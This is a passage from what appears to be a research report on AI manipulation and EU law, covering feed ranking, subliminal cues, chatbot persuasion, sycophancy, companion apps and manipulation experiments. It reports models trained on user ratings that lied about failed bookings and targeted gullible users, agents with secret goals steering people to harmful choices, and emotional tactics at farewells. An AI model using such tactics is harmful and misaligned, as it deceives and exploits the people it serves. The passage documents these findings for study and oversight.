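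The changes also made little difference to how long people spent on the platforms. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, so a platform can make its feed less divisive without losing much of its audience.

The experimental results are more consistent than the headlines suggest. Replacing a whole feed has not measurably changed how people feel about the other party, but re-ranking hostile or constructive posts has shifted those feelings by a point or two. Views on current events seem easier to influence than party loyalties. All these experiments measure average effects, which can hide a large effect on a few people.

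### Misdirection and temporal manipulation

Two examples of subliminal techniques in the European Commission's Guidelines come close to attention steering. One is misdirection, in which an AI system draws attention to some content to keep people from noticing other content, often by exploiting biases and weaknesses in attention. The other is temporal manipulation, in which a system changes how people perceive time as they interact with it, making them impatient or dependent.

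The Commission can call misdirection subliminal even though the user can plainly see whatever the system puts forward. It counts influence as subliminal when people are unaware of the influence itself, how it works or how it affects their decisions. Read literally, that would cover nearly every feed, as would the broadest definitions of covertness. The definition of misdirection sets a better limit because it requires the system to draw attention to one thing to hide another, whereas ordinary ranking leaves things out because nobody can read everything.

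Suppose a budgeting app earns commission on loans, and its AI system has learned that customers who notice their free overdraft rarely borrow. Whenever an account runs low, the system fills the screen with a loan offer and moves the overdraft notice to a page that few people open. This is misdirection, even if every word is accurate. The Commission points out that, under EU consumer law, accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. The case against the app would be much weaker if it merely ranked the loan first because the customer had clicked on loans before.

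Temporal manipulation covers only techniques that alter a person's sense of time. For example, a video app might hide the clock and adjust the pace of its clips so that an hour feels like ten minutes. Showing someone an advertisement at a weak moment does not alter their sense of time, so it fits better under purposefully manipulative techniques, which the Commission describes as typically exploiting biases, psychological vulnerabilities or situations that make people easier to influence. Other EU rules on addictive design and recommender systems may apply to the same features.

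A feed that learns to cultivate a taste could also count as purposefully manipulative. According to the Commission, the ban covers techniques that a system learns without anyone intending it, and the objective of distorting behaviour can be implicit in the system. However, the Commission exempts incidental manipulation if the provider takes appropriate precautions against likely significant harm, and it accepts that companies may legitimately pursue engagement. Maximising long-run engagement is therefore not enough to breach the ban. A provider would find it harder to call the effect incidental if it released the feed after its own tests showed that the feed was giving users an unwanted compulsion.

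Letting users switch the ranking off would help the provider, since the Commission treats user control as a sign of lawful persuasion. But the experiment on X suggests that this option may come too late for people who have used the feed for years. A provider that relies on it should also check whether the feed's influence fades after users switch the ranking off.

Even a clear case of misdirection breaches Article 5(1)(a) only if it materially distorts a decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. For the budgeting app, a regulator can point to the loan and what it cost. A social media feed affects thousands of small choices, and an experiment can show that a group's views changed without showing which people changed theirs. But the ban also covers groups, and the Commission asks for a plausible causal link rather than proof for each person, so such experiments would still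 be useful evidence.

Harm is the greater obstacle, especially when it is small for each person and spread over many. Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, argues in *Collective Societal Risks* (2026) that many design choices, each lawful on its own, can together shape behaviour on a large scale. Most engagement ranking fits this description. The ban is more likely to cover a system like the budgeting app, which hides a particular option from a particular customer at a measurable cost.

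## Suggestion: influencing what people believe

Suggestion can work through cues too brief or faint to perceive, such as a brand name flashed on a screen for a few hundredths of a second, or through anything a system tells people openly. The evidence that subliminal messages change minds is weak, and most of their effects are small and short-lived. There is better evidence that conversations with language models can change political views. They can move people's views by about ten points on a 100-point scale, and a small part of the change can last for months.

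### Cues below conscious perception

In a typical subliminal experiment, a computer shows a word very briefly and then covers it with a pattern, so participants cannot report what it was. The word may still act as a prime, making related ideas come to mind more easily and so affecting what people do next. Primes seem to work only when people already have a relevant desire. In *Subliminal priming and persuasion* (2002), Strahan, Spencer and Zanna found that hidden words about thirst made a matching advertisement more persuasive when people were already thirsty.

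Smarandescu and Shimp (2015), in *Drink coca-cola, eat popcorn, and choose powerade*, got similar results with hidden brand names. Thirsty participants were more likely to choose the brand in a simulated shop, but the effect disappeared when they chose 15 minutes after the cue. In an online experiment, *Who does Red Bull give wings to?*, 140 people were shown either a hidden "Red Bull" or a scrambled version of it. Those shown the real name were slightly keener to drink Red Bull (a correlation of 0.19), although the researchers could not control the exact timing on people's own screens.

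Psychologists disagree about how long such effects last. The usual view is that they last a few hundred milliseconds. *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos* (Muscarella, Brintazzoli and colleagues, 2013) found an influence on behaviour after five seconds. *Long-term Effects of Subliminal Priming on Academic Performance* (Lowery, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2007) reported that hidden words about intelligence improved students' marks in an exam one to four days later.

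That last result needs caution because priming research has a poor replication record. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) combined 351 studies and found an average effect on behaviour of 0.37 standard deviations. According to *Priming* (Replication Index, 2026), a blog critique of that analysis, 84% of the effects came from primes that people could see. Only three of the 224 research reports were preregistered, meaning the researchers fixed their plans before collecting data, and the preregistered studies found an effect of about 0.02.

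Small studies can produce such a gap. Suppose the true effect is 0.37 and a study has 30 people in each group. The result will be statistically significant only about three times in ten, when the measured difference is at least 0.52. If journals publish only the significant results, the published average will be too high, and it can look substantial even when the true effect is zero. Three preregistered reports are too few to prove that the effect is zero, but the larger average is weak evidence about cues that people cannot see.

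It is hard even to establish that a cue went unseen. In *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach*, researchers thoroughly trained six people to spot a hidden arrow, then tested whether it affected their reactions. The results were consistent with unconscious priming in three of them.

None of these experiments used an AI system, so any claim about what AI changes is an inference. An app that knows someone has just been for a run could show a hidden cue while they are thirsty and put a "buy" button on the screen seconds later, before the effect fades. It could also repeat the cue every day. *Subliminally and Supraliminally Acquired Long-Term Memories Jointly Bias Delayed Decisions* cites experiments in which people learned to associate repeated hidden cues with electric shocks or with success in a task. A company could also test thousands of cues and keep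 those that seem to increase sales, but if the true effects are close to zero, most of the cues it keeps will have done well by chance. AI makes subliminal influence easier to attempt, but there is little reason yet to think that AI makes such influence work.

### Ways to suggest a belief in words

A system that talks to people does not need hidden cues. Suppose the resident who is deciding how to vote on the new tram line asks a chatbot about it, and the chatbot's operator wants the line to fail. The chatbot has several ways to influence her:

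- **Framing** presents the same fact in the more useful light. A line that costs £200 million costs each of the city's 200,000 households about £1 a week over 20 years. People tend to judge the description in front of them and seldom work out the other one.
- **Selective facts** work as they do in a feed. Ten true points against the tram and none for it can pass for a fair sample of the evidence.
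- **Repetition** makes a claim familiar. Familiar statements are easier to process, and people tend to mistake that ease for truth, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.
- **A confident tone** suggests knowledge. Among people, confidence is at least a rough guide to expertise, but a language model can state a guess as firmly as a fact.
- **Tailoring** picks the argument most likely to matter to her, such as the loss of a cycle lane if she has mentioned cycling to work.
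- **Completing her sentences** can put an opinion into her own text. If she types "The tram is" into an email and the program offers "a waste of money", accepting takes one keystroke, and she may later treat the view as hers.

Li, Yi and Chen (2025) add in *Beyond Accuracy* that improving a model's accuracy can make the problem of tone worse, because users who find the model right most of the time may stop checking it. Their argument is conceptual rather than experimental, but they identify a real difficulty. Reducing errors is good, but users may be more likely to miss those that remain.

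### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Researchers have tested several of these methods on a large scale. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; results also published in *Science*) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

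A conversation with GPT-4o shifted people's views 2.9 points more than a 200-word message by the same model, making the conversation 41% more persuasive. The researchers then varied the model and how it argued.

Model size mattered less than many people had feared. Using ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. The researchers also built a reward model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, at least as high as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

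The most effective instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence. It produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from political psychology did worse than that basic instruction. They included moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out people's experiences and listens sympathetically. Framing may still work in other settings.

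Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

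The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The errors probably arise because a model pushed to produce many claims runs out of good ones. They have no downside for someone who cares only about persuading people.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI-generated content could be as persuasive as human writing in experiments. Later that year, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that newer models were more persuasive than expert humans. The three studies of political attitudes confirmed and extended the 2025 results on conversation and information. People discussed British policy questions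 by text with either an AI system or a human, while a control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

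The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves and were paid for about eight hours of research. As coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in persuasiveness was not statistically significant.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared entirely when the researchers limited its messages to about the length of the debaters' messages and made it wait about 92 seconds before each reply. Without these limits, its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly. The limits also reduced the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. This is strong evidence that the AI wins through volume rather than superior insight into people, although the limits changed speed and length as well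 as the number of claims.

Confident language did not explain the AI's lead either. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, and adjusting for emphasis and hedging did not reduce its advantage. Tone may still have an effect, since the researchers did not vary it independently.

Much of the persuasion wears off. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 2,782 of the participants rated their views again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

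A shift of 1.9 points is small for one person but could matter in a close vote, and a chatbot that someone uses every day could renew it. However, the participants were volunteers in a paid survey, and most people do not spend 15 minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot instructed to change their minds.

### Personal tailoring and writing assistants

Many warnings about AI persuasion concern messages tailored to each person's psychology. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested personalisation in three ways. They gave the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons, trained a model on conversations labelled with personal details, and used a reward model that took those details into account. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point.

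The larger study isolates the effect of tailoring, so it is the better guide to how much tailoring adds in a short political discussion. A well-known debate experiment seems to point the other way. In 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents basic facts about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64% of the debates that did not end in a tie. But the human opponents in that comparison did not have the facts, so the figure combines the effect of tailoring with any general advantage of GPT-4. Neither experiment tested a companion app that someone has used for a year, which has far more information to draw on.

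Writing assistants can influence people's opinions without arguing with them. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant whose suggestions tended to favour one side. The assistant's slant affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

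The second finding is more important because the survey had no suggestions to accept, whereas a slanted text might only mean that people accepted suggestions to save time. People may infer their views partly from what they have just written. Another possible explanation is that the suggestions brought some arguments to mind and crowded out others, which would also make the assistant a form of attention steering. Users have less reason to argue with a program that seems only to be helping them type than with a chatbot that takes a position.

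### Whether disclosing the tactics helps

If people do not notice the influence, an obvious remedy is to point it out. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, published in October 2026, tested an interface that does so during the conversation. In the study, 488 American adults sought advice from a chatbot on a subject they felt unsure about. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as high-risk decisions if they asked about managing money. It could use 17 tactics, including flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority.

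About half of the participants saw only the chat. After the chatbot's third reply, the others saw a notice warning that the chatbot might be manipulative. From then on, labels marked replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could click on one of these replies to see the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic and an explanation of the hidden aim it might serve.

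People without the disclosures moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot promoted. Those with the disclosures moved 3.3 points, a reduction of 78%, or half a standard deviation. They also trusted the chatbot's intentions less and considered its advice more biased. Yet their confidence in their answers rose by about 11 points, as it did in the other group.

Most users who saw the warnings did not confront the chatbot. About 40% of their messages carried the conversation forward, and fewer than 5% challenged its motives. They may have discounted what it said without saying so. Research on subliminal advertising suggests a similar process. In experiments by Verwijmeren and colleagues, reported in The Psychologist, a warning seemed to make people warier of acting on whatever came to mind, rather than stop the message from registering.

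The result is encouraging but would be hard to reproduce in a real product. The interface could identify the chatbot's tactics because the chatbot recorded its plan before each reply, and a company that was manipulating its customers would be unlikely to share such a plan. When the researchers tried to detect tactics from the text alone, their classifier agreed with human judges barely more often than chance, and the two judges agreed only moderately with each other.

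The test favoured the interface in other ways. The chatbot followed explicit harmful instructions, whereas a tendency that emerges from training may be subtler. Participants could tell fairly easily from the labels what the researchers considered the right response, which may have lowered some ratings. The measurements came straight after a single conversation, so they do not show whether people would start ignoring the labels after a few weeks, as they do with other warnings.

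### How much of this is manipulation

Most of these experiments measure how much people's beliefs changed, but sound evidence changes beliefs too. To show manipulation, an experiment would also have to show that the influence bypassed or undermined people's judgement.

Whether the political chatbots are manipulative depends largely on why more claims are more persuasive. With 37 claims, a person is more likely to come across the one argument that matters to them, which would be ordinary persuasion. But people may instead take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing them. That is closer to manipulation, especially if the system produces claims for that purpose. Hackenburg and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations with their 2026 data. They also considered whether long, fast messages leave people too little time to think of objections. Beliefs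 that people adopt without much thought tend to fade faster, but the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders' effect, which counts somewhat against this idea.

The evidence is clearer that people judged the claims poorly. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. This makes people easy to deceive, but not every error is deception, which has to be deliberate. A developer who sees accuracy fall and keeps training for persuasion is harder to excuse. That developer comes close to manipulation on Klenk's account, in which a manipulator does not care whether the method shows people any reasons.

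The disclosure experiment is more informative about manipulation because the chatbot hid its aim and used tactics chosen to exploit people. When the researchers later revealed that aim, participants lowered their ratings of the advice. On three of five measures, the drop was larger among those who had received no warnings. Participants' earlier opinions evidently depended in part on not knowing the chatbot's aim, as the hidden-influence view of manipulation would predict.

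Even here, the 15.3 points do not measure manipulation alone. Both groups talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment cannot show how far an honest adviser would have moved people by openly defending the same conclusion. Adding that comparison, and testing whether people can still tell good arguments from bad ones afterwards, would bring the research closer to measuring impaired judgement. In a study of 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure manipulation more directly.

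## Inducement: influencing what people do

Inducement is influence aimed at people's actions, and it can work without changing their beliefs. A countdown timer may lead a shopper to buy a coat today instead of thinking about it for a week, even though her opinion of the coat hasn't changed. The actions that matter most to companies are buying, disclosing personal information, staying on a service and following advice.

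### Routes to an act

Variable rewards mainly keep people on a service. Suppose a companion app sends a photo after every tenth message. Just after a photo arrives, the user knows that the next nine messages won't bring another, which makes it a natural time to stop. If each message instead has a one-in-ten chance of bringing a photo, the user gets as many photos on average, but the next message is always as likely to bring one as the last. Slot machines pay out this way, and a feed works similarly when good posts turn up at irregular intervals.

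Flattery and agreement make people more willing to follow advice and to come back. Guilt and the fear of missing out pressure people who are about to leave or turn down an offer. False urgency, such as an invented deadline, is used mostly to sell things, because it leaves people no time to compare prices.

Trust built over long use makes people more willing to disclose information and take advice. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that a chatbot with a human name, face and personality gains trust more easily, and that people are easier to exploit when they depend on someone emotionally. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which people disclosed more to humanlike agents and complied with them more often. Disclosures also make the other tactics more effective, since an app can time its offers for Sundays if a user has mentioned feeling lonely then.

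### How training can produce these tactics

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave an early demonstration of how training on users' ratings can produce tactics that nobody asked for. They started with a small open model from Meta that already behaved safely in almost all of their tests, and repeated a simple cycle:

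1. The model talks to simulated users, played by a language model.
2. The simulated users give its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
3. Training makes replies like the best-rated ones more probable and replies like the worst-rated ones less probable.
4. The updated model starts again with new conversations.

Harmful tactics appeared within a few rounds. When a flight-booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, because admitting the error earned bad ratings. It learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the risks.

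Most real people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so the researchers also ran the therapy-style conversations with only a few users who would. When these users made up 2% of the total, the model still learned to encourage their drug use, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 users approve only of encouragement and the other 980 approve only of sensible advice. A model that always gives sensible advice gets 980 thumbs up, and one that always encourages people gets 20. A model that can tell the two groups apart and respond accordingly gets all 1,000. Training therefore rewards the model for finding the users who approve only of encouragement, however few they are.

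The simulated users came with descriptions of their character, and those who rewarded encouragement were typically gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Real users don't come with such descriptions, but the targeting also worked when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, and a product that remembers past conversations has many other cues. Article 5(1)(b) might not cover such targeting, because gullibility alone is not one of the vulnerabilities it lists.

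The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour, even as 75% of the training data, improved the model's scores on standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful replies. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead talked users out of making one, which is harder to detect.

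The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes while planning to mislead them. This does not settle whether the model intended to manipulate anyone, since such written reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply.

Williams and colleagues did not test real users, and their largest model was small by current standards. They assumed that some people reward harmful replies, then showed how training on those rewards changes a model. They did not measure how often this happens in commercial products.

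### Sycophancy when people ask for advice

Later research on sycophancy has tested real people and commercial models. Sycophancy comes partly from human preferences. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) describes a 2024 analysis by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human raters often preferred sycophantic replies to truthful corrections. Models trained on those ratings had the same bias.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 AI models approved of what users had done or planned to do 49% more often, on average, than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post selected, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

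In an experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Some got a version about as sycophantic as leading commercial systems, and the rest got a non-sycophantic one. Those with the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. In separate related experiments, neither a friendlier tone nor telling people whether the advice came from a human or an AI changed the effect. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) noted in a preprint that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may be why users felt less need to make peace.

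These experiments compared two kinds of AI advice, so they do not show whether people would have done better with none. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared decisions made with and without a chatbot. Each of their 1,500 participants made 10 decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or went straight to their final choice.

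The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet users who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chat. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would drive users further apart. A version instructed to be more sycophantic brought users together less, but did not drive them apart. The most likely explanation is that users expect some flattery, discount it and still learn something from the facts.

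Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer sycophantic chatbots, but they compared the usual amount of flattery with very little, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared the usual amount with more. People may prefer roughly the amount of flattery they now get.

The effect of sycophancy probably also depends on the subject, because a quarrel, unlike most stock-market forecasts, involves people's opinion of themselves. The evidence that sycophancy makes decisions worse is therefore stronger for personal conflicts than for advice in general.

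### When users say goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, which gives the company a clear moment to intervene. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and 12% of those with the wellness app Flourish. In the longest conversations, the share could exceed half.

In their audit, five of the six companion apps used emotional tactics at this point, in 37.4% of their replies. In the experiment that followed, participants talked to a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then click a button to end the conversation or continue for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

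| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral farewell | – | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that there is something more to say | 16% | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in role-play | 13% | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 20% | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
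| Plea that the companion needs the user | 21% | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than a polite farewell did. The most effective was the hint, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." It worked through curiosity. The researchers repeated this part with 1,160 people and got a similar result whether the earlier conversation had lasted 5 or 15 minutes.

The other tactics often made people angry, and some wrote back to object. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed, although guilt might matter more in a months-long relationship than in a single conversation with an unfamiliar companion. People spent some of the extra time trying to leave politely. Among 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, 75% included another statement that the user wanted to leave, and 43% included a polite response.

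The hint was also the least risky tactic for the company, because people were no more likely to want to quit the app after it than after a neutral farewell. A company that responded only to complaints might remove the pleading and keep the hint.

### Agents with a hidden objective

A company may be able to make a model manipulate people just by instructing it to, without training it to do so. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, using GPT-4o and 233 participants. Some participants faced financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and others faced emotional ones, such as how to deal with criticism at work.

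Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. For example, one harmful product looked cheap but needed a subscription that would eventually take the buyer over budget. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent for at least ten turns and rated them again.

The researchers told one agent to act in the user's interest. The other two had a secret scoring system that gave 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones and none for the good one. One of these agents also had a list of established manipulation tactics.

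In the financial decisions, participants moved towards a harmful option in about 60% of cases with either manipulative agent. For the neutral agent, Sabour and colleagues give two figures, 28% and 36%. In the emotional decisions, the shares were about 42% with the manipulative agents and 13% with the neutral one. The list of tactics made almost no difference, so a hidden objective was enough to move participants towards harmful options.

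The agent with the list mostly relied on being pleasant. In the emotional decisions, it tried to make the user feel good in 46% of its replies and used guilt in 5%. Even in the financial decisions, it used false urgency in only 3% of its replies, so the study provides little evidence about how well urgency works.

Most participants described the manipulative agents as helpful. In the financial decisions, 13% of those with the basic manipulative agent and 29% of those with the one equipped with tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked. In the emotional decisions, fewer than 10% did so with either agent.

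The decisions were hypothetical and the products had no brand names, so participants lost nothing by following bad advice. People spending their own money would probably be more careful. But the researchers excluded people with physical or mental health conditions, some of whom might have been easier to influence. The large gap between the agents is good evidence that hidden objectives can influence choices, but the exact percentages would probably be different in a real shop.

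### Benefits and emotional dependence

Companion apps can help people. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier research showing that conversations with an AI companion can reduce loneliness, largely because users feel heard. Bengio and colleagues report that specialist mental health chatbots can produce small to moderate improvements in depression, and that they are valuable partly because they are always available. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) summarises interviews in which users also valued the chance to practise social situations.

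The same qualities may encourage dependence, here meaning an intense emotional need that persists even when the relationship is bad for the person. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, some users reported reactions resembling grief. According to OpenAI figures cited by Bengio and colleagues, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment. With 700 million weekly users, that would be about a million people. These figures are not evidence that ChatGPT caused the attachment or harmed all of these users.

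The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and followed up with 439 of them after an average of 12 months. Those who had used the chatbots most intensively at the start tended to confide in them more a year later and to use them more for companionship. People who were still heavily engaged spent less time with others in person and reported lower well-being.

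The statistical links to well-being were small, and nearly two-thirds of participants did not complete the second survey. That survey measured both time with other people and well-being, so unhappiness may have led people to withdraw and turn to chatbots, rather than the other way round.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. Three weeks with an assigned companion may be too short for a strong attachment to form, but the result is evidence against treating all companion apps as addictive.

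### Severe cases

Reports that AI systems contributed to suicide or violence rest on very different kinds of evidence. Krook discusses a Belgian man who killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him to do so. That account comes from a newspaper interview with his widow, not from a court.

In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in the United States, alleging that one of its chatbots had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court ruled on the allegation.

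Two British cases have led to official findings. In 2023, an English court sentenced Jaswant Singh Chail, who had planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. A chatbot had told him that he was not mad and that he would succeed. The messages are evidence of encouragement, but they do not prove that he would have given up the plan without it. In the other case, a coroner found that self-harm content on social media had contributed to a teenager's death. Recommender systems had selected much of that content, so the finding concerns feeds rather than chatbots. Coroners in England do not decide legal liability.

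Bengio and colleagues find no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental illness, but they cite research suggesting that vulnerable people use chatbots more and that chatbots can amplify delusions. About 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 490,000 people, show signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania, so even a small additional risk in this group could affect many people.

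A sycophantic chatbot could plausibly make a delusion worse by continuing to agree when a friend might object. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites an analysis by Moore and colleagues, who found high rates of sycophantic messages in the chat logs of people who had suffered psychological harm. To establish how much sycophancy contributed, researchers would also need logs from similar people who were not harmed.

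## Manipulative capacity: how it is measured and what counts as high

A system's manipulative capacity is how much it can change people's beliefs or behaviour by manipulative means. Researchers cannot observe this ability directly, but they can measure how often the system uses manipulative tactics (its propensity) and how much people change as a result (its efficacy).

A system can have a high propensity to manipulate but low efficacy, or the reverse. A shopping assistant that tells every customer to hurry has a high propensity, but its efficacy is low if customers find this irritating and leave. Another assistant might try to mislead only one customer in a hundred but succeed almost every time it tries.

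Capacity also includes what a system could do if someone tried to make it manipulate people. A model that refuses to manipulate anyone may be very good at it once a fraudster gets around its safety training. OpenAI therefore plans to test dangerous abilities on versions of its models that almost never refuse (*Preparedness Framework*, 2025). It treats any single result as a lower bound, because people may later find better ways to bring out the ability.

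### An experiment with 10,101 people

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study that measured propensity and efficacy separately. They ran nine experiments on one model, Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health in three countries. The 10,101 participants were in the United States (3,749), the United Kingdom (3,590) and India (2,762).

Participants first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, this was their support for a proposal such as reforming India's farm subsidies. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer side effects. The researchers then assigned each person at random to one of three conditions:

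- In the card condition, participants read six cards that together favoured one side, and did not talk to an AI.
- In the goal-only condition, they had at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a hidden instruction to win them over to one side. The researchers told it not to deceive people or make things up.
- In the manipulation condition, Gemini had a hidden goal as well as instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.

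Participants then gave their view again. The researchers counted a view as flipped if it crossed the scale's midpoint to the side the cards or the chatbot favoured, so a move from 49 to 51 was enough. When a participant was neutral or already leaned that way, the researchers counted the view as strengthened if it moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

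They also gave participants two chances to act on their view. One involved no money, such as signing a petition or asking to see a professional adviser. In the other, participants could donate a small cash bonus to a campaign group, invest it in their chosen funds or spend it on a trial of the supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants learned this only at the end.

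The table shows the percentage of participants with each outcome, calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Subject and outcome | Cards | Goal only | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Policy: view flipped | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| Policy: donated | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17 | 42 | 49 |
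| Finance: view flipped | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Health: view strengthened | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| Health: view flipped | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios. In the finance experiments, 327 people in the manipulation condition flipped and 175 did not, so the odds of flipping were 327/175, or 1.87. With the cards, the odds were 153/282, or 0.54. Dividing 1.87 by 0.54 gives an odds ratio of about 3.4, where 1 would mean no difference. An odds ratio can sound larger than the change it describes. Here, 65% of people flipped in the manipulation condition and 35% flipped with the cards, which is slightly less than a twofold difference.

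Gemini had its largest effects in finance, where the odds ratio for strengthening a view reached 4.76 with the manipulative version. On policy, both versions of the chatbot changed more views than the cards did and persuaded more people to sign the petition, but the difference in donations was not statistically significant. In health, the manipulative version flipped more views than the cards did, and the goal-only version strengthened fewer views than the cards did. Neither version had a significant effect on what people did about their health.

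The cards partly explain these differences between topics. The health cards were written as reviews from a focus group and changed more minds than the cards in the other experiments. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health. The researchers suggest that the model's built-in caution on medical topics may have made it stick closely to the information it was given.

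### Whether more manipulation has more effect

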